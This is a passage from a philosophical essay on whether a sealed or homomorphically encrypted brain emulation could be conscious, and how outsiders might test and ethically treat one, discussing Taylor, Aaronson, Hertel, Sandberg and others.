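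Even the full experiment with Quall-E couldn't show which of these views is right if the results matched quantum theory's predictions. Aaronson's condition changes none of those predictions, so someone who thinks Quall-E is conscious and someone who thinks it isn't would expect the same results. A failure to exceed the limit would be more informative if the computer worked properly in every other test, because it might mean that thinking itself disturbs quantum states, in which case a thinking machine could never be physically closed.

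## Could a mind be conscious if no outsider could decode it?

Outsiders can't observe Hanna's day in a physically closed run because no record of it leaves the machine. An encrypted run produces a record that anyone can copy but nobody can read without the key. A functionalist who believes Hanna is conscious in the closed run has to decide whether she is still conscious in the encrypted run, when nobody can recognise the computation as hers.

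### Calculating with unreadable numbers

The simplest example uses single bits. Let addition work as it does for odd and even numbers, so that 1 + 1 = 0, and encrypt each bit by adding a secret key bit to it:

| | First bit | Second bit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Encrypted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row can add the encrypted bits and get 0. The owner of the keys adds the two key bits to get a combined key of 1, then adds that to the 0 to get 1, the correct sum of the original bits. The person who added the encrypted bits never learns the original bits.

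This method doesn't work for multiplication. With the same keys, the bits 1 and 1 become 0 and 1, whose product is 0, but it should be 1. For the bits 1 and 0, the encrypted product is also 0, which is correct. Whether the result needs correcting depends on the hidden bits, so no combined key works in both cases.

Multiplication matters because a computer can build every operation from NOT, which amounts to adding 1, and AND, which is multiplication. An encryption scheme that allows unlimited addition and multiplication therefore lets a computer run any program on encrypted data. Gentry (2009) described the first such scheme. As Gentry explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, a worker without the key can then process the data however they like, but the result stays encrypted too.

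A toy scheme with whole numbers shows what made this difficult. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, pick a small number that is odd for 1 and even for 0, and add a random multiple of the key. To decrypt, divide by the key and check whether the remainder is odd or even. Two encryptions of 1 might be

5 + 7 × 101 = 712,  7 + 5 × 101 = 512

Their sum, 1,224, leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, as 1 + 1 should. Their product, 364,544, leaves 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. But the small numbers grow with every multiplication. If the worker multiplies by 712 again, the small number becomes 5 × 35 = 175, which is larger than the key, so the remainder is 74 and the result wrongly decrypts to 0.

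Gentry's solution was to give the computer an encrypted copy of the key and have it run the decryption procedure on the data while everything stayed encrypted. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a smaller number inside, so the calculation can continue. In Hanna's emulation, this would add an enormous amount of computation between one simulated moment and the next.

The encrypted computer also can't follow an instruction such as "if the neuron fires, reset its voltage", because it can't tell whether the neuron has fired. It has to calculate both outcomes and combine them. If f is an encrypted bit that is 1 when the neuron fires, then

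V(next) = f × V_reset + (1 − f) × V_calculated

The second term is zero when f is 1, and the first is zero when f is 0. The computer therefore performs the same operations in the same order whether Hanna is braking for a cyclist or thinking about lunch. It never skips a branch, so Maudlin's worry about idle machinery applies less here than in an ordinary emulation.

### A key in another galaxy

Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with the thought experiment that connects this kind of encryption to consciousness. If somebody encrypted a simulation of your brain, ran it, and hid the only copy of the key in another galaxy, would the computer be producing your experiences?

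Aaronson's answer depends on the proposal that a conscious system must amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. He points out that we can't assume those fluctuations are encrypted. They happen "in the clear", so they leak information. If Hanna's next thought depended on a few molecules near a sodium channel, some physical part of the machine would have to contain those molecules or something like them, and an outsider could observe that part.

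This limits how completely anyone could hide a mind that met Aaronson's condition, but it doesn't affect the digital Hanna. The noise in her brain model comes from random digits on the tape, which the engineers encrypt along with everything else. Aaronson's condition would exclude her even without encryption. If she ran on a machine that did meet the condition, an outsider who saw only the fluctuations would know the noise in her brain but not the state it acted on.

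### Taylor's three steps

In October 2025 Jessica Taylor argued in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that the hidden computation probably is conscious. She assumes that a digital emulation can be conscious, that the complete physical state of the universe fixes which mental states exist in it, and that some homomorphic encryption can resist even quantum computers. She then reasons in three steps:

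1. Encrypting a conscious emulation doesn't remove its experiences if the key is nearby.
2. Moving the key further away doesn't remove them either.
3. Nor does destroying the key once it is far away.

Nobody has proved that secure encryption of this kind exists. A proof would also settle whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Many homomorphic schemes rely on the apparent difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, mentions no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which can also support homomorphic encryption, so the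 attack weakens the theoretical case at most for schemes whose lattices have extra algebraic structure.

For the first step, Taylor imagines a company that encrypts the emulations it employs, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The decrypted results are exactly what the unencrypted workers would have produced, perhaps including papers about consciousness. Whatever part of the brain model gives rise to experience is undamaged, and Taylor doubts that encryption alone could have removed the experience, because you "can't get something from nothing".

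A functionalist who cares only about behaviour has to accept that an encrypted mind could be conscious. One who cares about inner organisation doesn't have to yet, since a table of stored answers can give the right results without being organised like a brain. Taylor calls people who accept digital minds but not encrypted ones "picky", but their position is reasonable if encryption destroys the organisation that matters. The first of the three steps is therefore the hardest to establish.

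The second step is much safer. Taylor moves the key a light-year away, one centimetre at a time. If Hanna is conscious with the key in the room and unconscious with it a light-year away, her experience must either stop at some particular centimetre or fade along the way, even though the computer does exactly the same thing throughout. The engineers could also finish the run with the key far away, bring it back, and read in the decrypted record that her head ached at ten. Decryption is unlikely to have created that headache, or the rest of her seventeen hours of experience, because it is a short procedure that works the same way on a brain model and on a payroll.

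The third step assumes that what Hanna experiences depends on what is happening where she is. If destroying a distant key immediately changed what she did, the effect would have travelled faster than light. If it ended her experience without changing anything she did, someone who later guessed the key would bring the experience back, again with no sign inside the machine. Taylor finds it implausible that guessing a number could do this, because the process of guessing has nothing in common with how a brain works.

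One objection is that physics may not allow anyone to destroy a key completely. If the engineers burned it, the light and heat would still carry away traces of it. Taylor replies that the traces could fall into a black hole, and that a mind's present state shouldn't depend on them anyway.

### What remains when the key is gone

Losing the key makes the data unrecoverable in the one-bit example but not, in principle, in Gentry's kind of encryption. If somebody destroys the key bits in the table, the encrypted 0 and 0 could equally have come from any pair of bits, so nobody could tell from them that the originals were 1 and 0. The whole-number scheme uses a single key for a huge amount of data. With enough encrypted numbers, practically only the right key leaves small remainders for all of them, so an outsider could in principle find it by trying every possibility. If that took 2^128 attempts,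 a common target for secure systems, a machine making 10^18 attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years.

Without the key, therefore, nobody can read Hanna's day in practice, but the contents of the computer's memory still determine it. This supports the third step better than the comparison with distant events does. Destroying the key means that somebody would have to search the memory, but it doesn't change what the memory contains.

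The distinction also helps with a worry that a reader raised in a comment on the post. If minds can be encrypted, perhaps every string of bits encodes every possible mind, since some key would turn it into any record one likes. This is true if the key can be as long as the record. Given a random string of a million bits and a million-bit record of part of Hanna's day, one can always make a key that converts the string into the record by listing the places where they differ. But all the information about Hanna is then in the key.

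Short keys don't allow this. There are only 2^1,000 keys of 1,000 bits, while there are 2^1,000,000 records of a million bits. For a fixed method of decryption that pairs strings with records one to one, the chance that any of those keys turns the random string into Hanna's record is at most

2^1,000 / 2^1,000,000 = 2^−999,000

Adele Lopez, commenting on Taylor's post, suggested using simplicity in this way to limit which interpretations count. She named k-complexity as the measure, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A rule that reads Hanna's day into a cooling cup of tea would have to be about as long as the record of the day, while the rule for reading it from the encrypted computer is a short program and a key.

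Being easy to decode isn't enough to show that a run is conscious, because an encrypted recording of her day would also decode with a short key. If the recording isn't conscious unencrypted, encrypting it won't make it conscious. For a run to be conscious, encrypted or not, its states must produce one another in the way the brain's do.

### Are the hidden states the machine's own?

J Bostock, another commenter on Taylor's post, doubts that encryption disturbs the organisation at all. Encryption is a reversible map from one set of states to another, so anyone who could find a causal model of the brain in the ordinary computer should be able to find the same model in the encrypted one. Taylor replied that the search would take impossibly long without the key, but the model could still exist even if nobody could find it.

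Bostock is plainly right about the one-bit method. If each memory cell keeps its own key bit, encrypting the memory only swaps the labels 0 and 1 in some of the cells. Gentry's kind of encryption does more. It replaces each bit with a long number. Many different numbers can stand for the same bit, and the numbers change each time the computer refreshes them, so an outsider can't even tell that a neuron's voltage has returned to an earlier value.

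Kanai and Ma require that the states carrying a mind's organisation be real causal divisions in the machine and not an observer's groupings. What this implies for encryption is a matter of analysis here, not a verdict of theirs. Suppose one stored number, 712, stands for a bit of a neuron's voltage, and consider two ways an engineer might change it:

| Change to the stored number | Hidden bit | Later decrypted states | Later raw memory |
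|---|---|---|---|
| 712 replaced by 512 | Still 1 | The same as before | Different |
| 712 replaced by 610 (4 + 6 × 101) | Now 0 | Different, as if the voltage had changed | Different |

The middle columns count in favour of the encrypted mind being conscious. Numbers that stand for 1 have systematically different effects on what follows from numbers that stand for 0, and this would be so even if nobody knew about the number 101. Each neuron's hidden voltage affects the others just as it does in the sealed run. Nothing like this is true of a rock, or of an idle disk beside a watch.

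The last column supports the sceptic's view. To anyone without the key, both changes turn one stream of random-looking numbers into another. In an ordinary computer, a circuit behaves physically differently depending on whether a stored bit is 0 or 1, but no component of the encrypted computer responds to the hidden bit itself. Only a device with the key can tell the two groups of numbers apart. If Kanai and Ma's criterion requires the machine's own parts to distinguish the groups, the encrypted emulation seems to fail.

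But a decoder holding the key, attached to the computer's output, would then supply what was missing, even if nobody switched it on until eleven at night. Hanna's headache at ten would depend on an idle device, a kind of dependence Maudlin found absurd. It makes more sense to count a division as the machine's own if the machine's workings follow it, whether or not any part displays it. There is also a physical reason to say that the division doesn't come from an observer. The computer contains an encrypted copy of the key and uses it to refresh its data, and if an engineer replaced it with a copy of another key, the calculation would fail.

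A functionalist who accepts this reading can take Taylor's first step, but with less confidence than for an ordinary emulation. The encrypted computer does much more than reproduce Hanna's neurons, and nobody yet has a theory of how much extra machinery a system can have and still keep a mind's organisation.

### What complete knowledge of physics would leave out

Taylor concludes from the three steps that a mind can know something that nobody can efficiently infer from the physical facts, and calls this "mind exceeds physics". Suppose the engineers print the decryption key on a card and put it in the glovebox of the simulated bus, where Hanna reads it. On Taylor's view, she then knows what it says. A physicist with a complete description of every particle in the computer couldn't work out what she knows in any reasonable time.

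"Efficiently" here means that the number of steps in the calculation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For n = 128, n³ is about 2 million, whereas 2^n, which grows too fast to count as efficient, is about 3.4 × 10^38. Taylor allows the physicist a quantum computer, the most powerful kind of computer that known physics is thought to permit.

She then asks whether all the facts about reality, which may go beyond the physical facts, would be enough to work out the contents of Hanna's mind efficiently. There are three possible answers:

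| Taylor's name for the option | Can one efficiently work out the mind from all the facts about reality? |
|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality | No, not even with whatever computing power reality itself has |
| Reality exceeds physics, computationally | Yes, but only with more computing power than physics allows |
| Reality exceeds physics, informationally | Yes, with ordinary physical computing power, because reality contains facts that the physical description leaves out |

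To illustrate the second option, Taylor uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Creatures in such a grid could encrypt messages with RSA, a method that quantum computers can break. Their world has no quantum computers, but ours permits them, so we could read messages that no creature in the grid could decode. Our universe might likewise run on something more powerful than its physics suggests. Taylor thinks this option has the fewest conceptual problems, but she wonders why we would then find ourselves in a universe with weaker computers.

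Under the third option, large-scale facts, such as facts about minds, would be part of reality in their own right rather than just summaries of what the particles are doing. Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive, because it seems to leave nowhere for Hanna's experience to be produced. The other two contradict strict physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. She says she doesn't know what to think, but on balance accepts that one of those two is true.

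Bostock finds the first of the three options the most natural, and sees no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should let someone compute its contents efficiently. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97. Finding the factors of a number thousands of digits long may take longer than the age of the universe, but that doesn't mean they exist somewhere outside the number. Another reader made the same point with rainbows. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if that would be hard to calculate from the positions of the molecules.

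Taylor answers that the two cases need the same explanation, and that beliefs are special because somebody has access to them. On this view, if Hanna's thoughts are the result of a very hard calculation, the calculation must be happening somewhere. This is a fair demand, but the encrypted computer already meets it by updating every simulated neuron at every step. Her thoughts result from those updates. Only an outsider trying to read her thoughts needs to do the hard calculation, which is the search for the key.

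So Taylor's argument gives functionalists a good reason to think that an unreadable mind is possible, but a much weaker one to give up physicalism. Lopez's comment supports this conclusion by replacing the mind with a simulated robot whose sensors register facts about its surroundings. An encrypted robot could register a wall that no outsider could efficiently detect in the computer's memory, so the puzzle arises even for a machine that nobody thinks has experiences.

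Others inside the simulation can still understand Hanna. A passenger can see her rub her forehead and ask whether she has a headache, because their brains are encrypted under the same key. One reader suggested that an outside observer could use this. Many homomorphic schemes have a public key, which lets anyone encrypt new data but not decrypt it. The observer could use it to encrypt an emulation of their own brain, add it to the run, and observe Hanna from inside the simulation. However, anything the copy learned would come out of the computer encrypted, like everything else.

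## How could outsiders tell whether an isolated emulation is conscious?

The engineers could open a channel to Hanna's computer to look at what the machine is doing or to send something in, such as a question. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes simulation software as having interfaces for both. The engineers could look without changing Hanna's day, but anything they sent in would change it.

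### Looking in and asking questions

In the sealed run, each state depends only on the one before it. An engineer can copy the computer's memory without changing it, so the next state is the same as it would have been without the copying. Even if the program has to pause for an hour, Hanna can't notice, because her watch is part of the program. She is no longer strictly isolated, since information has left the computer, but nothing inside it is different. A physically closed run is an exception, because copying its states creates the trace that the run was designed not to leave. In an encrypted run, the copy is unreadable without the key.

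A question works differently. Suppose the engineers speak through the radio of the simulated bus, and let v stand for what they say. The rule for the brain model and town together becomes

s(t+1) = H(s(t), v(t))

Until ten o'clock, v was always zero. Any other value changes the rest of Hanna's day, and because brains are chaotic, one word could alter everything she does afterwards. To avoid this, the engineers can copy the whole state at ten, question the copy, and let the original continue. They then have two emulations with the same history up to ten, and if emulations are conscious, the engineers are responsible for both.

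Outsiders can learn a good deal without asking anything. Hanna talks to passengers all day, and the engineers can work out her words, such as a complaint about a headache, from the commands her brain model sends to her simulated throat. In the input-deprived run she has no throat, but her brain model may still send the commands. Reading thoughts that she doesn't try to express would be harder. Linssen and Koene note that nobody can yet decode the meaning of neural firing in general.

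### What Hanna's word is worth

Suppose the copy says that it is conscious. If the emulation is accurate, it gives the answer the biological Hanna would have given, whether or not it has experiences. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The copy's answer is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence that the copy is conscious.

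The answer is still evidence that the emulation works. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that their model is accurate and a 60% chance that an accurate model would be conscious, and they assume that a faulty one would not be. Before asking, they should put the chance that it is conscious at 30%. Suppose also that an accurate model would talk sensibly about its experiences 95% of the time, and a faulty one 5% of the time. After one sensible answer, the chance that the model is accurate rises to 95%, and the chance that it is conscious rises to 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Further answers cannot raise it above 60%, because the remaining doubt is about whether functionalism is true, and functionalists and their opponents expect the same answers from an accurate emulation. If the copy denied having any experiences, that would mostly suggest a fault in the model, since Hanna wouldn't have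 denied hers.

Anders Sandberg is more hopeful. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that once people can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious and is in pain, "we will start getting philosophically relevant information".

One defense of this view starts from what causes such reports. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that accurate human emulations would be conscious. They also argue that a plausible theory of consciousness should explain why people talk about consciousness and how their beliefs about it depend on it. If Hanna's headaches help to cause her complaints about them, and the emulation's complaints have the same kind of cause, then the emulation probably has headaches too. This is a serious argument for functionalism, but it rests on how the emulation works, so someone could make it before the emulation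 had said anything. A biological naturalist would reply that the cause in Hanna's case is living tissue, which the emulation only models.

Reports are even weaker evidence of consciousness when engineers have trained a model to produce them. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training networks on recordings of brain activity and behaviour until they predict both, along with any conscious states the subject can report. Recording fifteen rodents for two years would supply about 100 trillion data points, roughly the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. These networks need not copy the brain's mechanisms, so some would be imitations rather than emulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

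Mitelut conjectures that such models could also have experiences, because conscious states depend on the pattern of neural activity and not on what caused it. The evidence is that surgeons can produce images, emotions and even a desire to act by stimulating the brains of awake patients. But those patients were already conscious, and the surgeons were stimulating living tissue. The conjecture also seems to imply that Zuboff's scattered brain, whose neurons fire in the right order without affecting one another, would be conscious.

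### Asking about the day afterwards

At eleven o'clock, the engineers could reconnect the cable and ask Hanna about her day, as sleep researchers ask people about their dreams. She could remember it only if her synapses had changed during the run, and in the largest brain models so far, synapses don't change. With fixed synapses, she might say that nothing had happened since six, even if the day had been vivid. In Live Science, Sandberg describes a similar case, in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup that lacks its most recent memories.

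Hanna could also remember a day that the computer she is running on never ran. If the engineers saved her state at eleven and loaded it onto a new machine, the Hanna on that machine would describe seventeen hours of driving and conversation. Her memories would be evidence that some computer had run that day, which the engineers' records already show, but not that anyone had felt it.

Memory is more useful for studying the input-deprived run, if one already accepts that emulations can be conscious. Hanna's reports can then help determine whether her brain model was dreaming or in something like dreamless sleep, because the two states would leave different memories.

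The engineers would have two advantages over sleep researchers. If Hanna said she had dreamed of the sea at ten o'clock, they could look up what her simulated visual cortex was doing then, which would help them catch dreams she made up on waking. They could also save her state every minute, start a copy from each saved state with its senses reconnected, and ask what had just been going through its mind. This would give 1,020 reports from a single day without disturbing the original run, whereas every awakening in a sleep laboratory interrupts the sleep under study. But it would also create 1,020 more emulations, each of which might be conscious and might object to being switched off.

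### Tests of accuracy and tests of consciousness

Linssen and Koene propose the most thorough set of tests for an emulation. Some compare its network activity with a brain's, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are and how strongly they synchronise. These tests can reveal faults in the simulation. For example, if the time steps are too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and the effect disappears as the steps get shorter.

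Other tests compare the emulation with the original person. In one, the subject watches a sequence of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one a set number of places back. Others cover planning, language, movement and social understanding. The examiners can also ask about private memories, since a scan that misses synapses might erase or distort some of them. The emulation should match the original rather than score highly, so if Hanna is dyslexic, her emulation should be too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the upload, because life as an emulation would probably change a person's character.

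They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for showing that an emulation is accurate. They set aside the debate over whether an accurate emulation would be conscious and assume for the sake of argument that emulation will succeed. Some of their tests come from consciousness research, such as checking whether someone follows the plot of a film, but an accurate emulation would pass these for the same reason it would pass the letter test.

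The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test for consciousness. Examiners ask a machine about ideas that people seem to grasp through their own experience, such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving death as a mind without a body. Before the test, developers would have to keep the machine from learning how humans talk about consciousness, because otherwise it could repeat what it had read.

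Hanna's emulation can't meet this condition, because she had heard people talk about feelings, ghosts and souls for decades before the scan, and isolating the emulation doesn't erase what she learned. The engineers might scan a newborn baby and raise the emulation in a simulated world where nobody mentions such things. If it started to wonder whether it could leave its body, it would not have got the idea from anyone's words. But it would still have a copy of a human brain, and the biological child might have had the same thought in the same surroundings. Schneider and Turner's precaution keeps a machine from picking up human ideas through language, but it doesn't exclude ideas that an emulation produces because its brain is a copy of a human one.

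The engineers could also apply brain-based measures of consciousness to the simulated neurons. To measure the perturbational complexity index, they would send a simulated pulse into Hanna's emulated cortex instead of a magnetic one. If the emulation is accurate, the result will be about the same as for her living brain in the same state.

Abnormal activity in an emulation would be more informative than normal activity. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gave two examples of what would count as evidence that an emulated animal wasn't conscious. The first was electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would suggest a poor copy. The second was activity resembling an epileptic seizure, during which an animal is probably unconscious. Neither sign helps outsiders judge whether an accurate emulation that is behaving normally is conscious.

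| Test | What the engineers must send in | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing spontaneous firing | Nothing | The model is accurate |
| Tests of memory, skill and personality | Questions and tasks | The model is accurate |
| Schneider and Turner's questions | Questions | The system is conscious, if it got its ideas from neither human talk nor a copied human brain |
| Complexity of the simulated response | A simulated pulse | The model is in a state like waking or dreaming |
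| Integrated information in the hardware | In principle, every possible state of the machine | The machine is conscious, if integrated information theory is true |

The last test could distinguish between two computers running the same emulation, but only someone who already accepted the theory would trust the result.

### Hertel's limit on automatic detectors

Perhaps a program could examine other programs and report which of them would be conscious. A sealed emulation would suit such a detector, because the program and all its data are available at the start. Hertel (2025), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, argues that no unconscious program could do this infallibly for every program. The proof adapts Turing's argument that no program can always tell whether another will ever stop:

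1. Suppose that D is an unconscious program that always gives the right answer.
2. A programmer uses D to build a contrary program, C. When C receives the text of a program, it asks D whether that program would be conscious if it ran with its own text as input.
3. If D answers yes, C stops. If D answers no, C runs a program that is conscious.
4. The programmer gives C its own text. If D answers yes, C stops without having had any experience. If D answers no, C goes on to have one. D is wrong either way.

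The proof requires D to be unconscious because C runs D as one of its parts. If running D involved experience, a "yes" in the last step could be correct.

Hertel also considers detectors that only have to determine whether a program becomes conscious within its first n steps, and argues that such a detector is possible if consciousness obeys physical laws and a simulation can show which laws came into play. The detector works by simulating the program, so on Hertel's assumptions it is conscious too. By an argument like the one above, an unconscious detector can't always be right if it has to finish a certain number of steps before the program does. Hertel suggests that a detector may have to be conscious to detect consciousness.

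These results depend on strong assumptions. Hertel assumes that consciousness comes from certain computations, whatever machine carries them out, and that a simulation of a conscious machine is conscious. If Hanna's brain is conscious because of what it computes, her emulation is conscious by assumption. Seth and the supporters of integrated information theory reject these assumptions, so the theorem can't settle their dispute with functionalists. The argument for the time-limited detector also assumes that a simulation could flag a law of consciousness as it might flag gravity. This assumes most of what a detector would have to discover, and Hertel acknowledges that building one would require a solution to the hard problem.

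The main theorem also allows for very good detectors. It shows only that no detector program can be right about every possible program, because a program can be designed to defeat it. A detector might still be right about every emulation of a human brain, just as programmers can often prove that particular programs will stop, although no method works for all of them. Hertel shows that the same proof would apply to any effect that some computations produce and simple ones don't, provided that simulations produce it too. The effect could even be making Napoleon's ghost appear. So the limit comes from demanding a perfect program rather than from anything peculiar to experience. The theorem doesn't cover physical instruments.

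### Acting without an answer

Even if no test can settle whether an emulation is conscious, people have to decide how to treat it. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The principle of assuming the most is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and to treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's. Ars Technica reports that the principle no longer applies when there is evidence against consciousness, such as abnormal brain activity.

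Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out pain signals altogether. This would make the emulation less accurate, so it would be of little use in pain research. It also wouldn't prevent fear or boredom. Sandberg told Live Science that it is better to assume emulated people have feelings and deserve rights, even if one has doubts.

Pausing Hanna doesn't hurt her while the pause lasts, and she can't tell whether it lasted a second or a century. But never restarting her would harm her, and BioEdge raises the possibility that emulations could claim a right to run from time to time.

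Sandberg says death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity. Deleting an emulation may be reversible. If the engineers erase Hanna at eleven but keep the tape from six o'clock, with its random digits, they can recreate her exactly by rerunning the day. That would also repeat the headache, and people disagree about whether an identical repeat adds any suffering. If they erase every copy of the tape, they should treat the deletion as they would killing her.

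**Never making contact.** Leaving Hanna alone may not be the safest choice, because if she is conscious, the engineers are keeping a person in a place she can't leave. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds "invisibly" inside private computers. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services, with inspections by a digital mind that reports any crime and then discards its memories of everything else. *Sims and Vulnerability* likewise treats the vulnerability of emulated minds as mainly a matter for institutions rather than individual ethics. An inspector could check on Hanna by reading the machine's states, without altering her day. If she had consented before the scan, she could also withdraw by saying an agreed word aloud, and a program monitoring her speech could stop the run. In the input-deprived version, the engineers would have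 to rely on her attempts to speak. Under Sandberg's principle, they would need as good a reason to run that version as to put a living volunteer through total sensory deprivation.

Caution could mean having to keep brain-damaged emulations running. Early scans may produce such emulations, and if nobody is allowed to end the life of a person in the same condition, nobody should be allowed to switch off the emulation either. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge, foresees many emulated "patients" that use significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

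The principle could increase suffering if taken literally. Suppose a laboratory can run an experiment on 100 living mice or 400 emulated ones, and there is a 10% chance that emulated mice feel pain. Someone who counts every emulated mouse as fully conscious would choose the living mice, but someone who weighs the harm by its probability would count the 400 emulated mice as 40 living ones and choose the emulations. However, nobody can justify 10% over 1% or 60%, and a laboratory that wanted to use emulations would have a motive to pick a low figure. A fixed rule is harder to abuse, but it should at least allow researchers to replace living animals with an equal number of emulated ones.

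Caution is also less demanding if the engineers can store an emulation instead of running it. Running a human emulation might take megawatts for as long as it continued, while storing one would take far less power. Hanna's 100 trillion synapses would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Bostrom and Shulman propose keeping saved copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. The engineers could likewise save Hanna if they couldn't afford to keep running her, and restart her if she turned out to be conscious.
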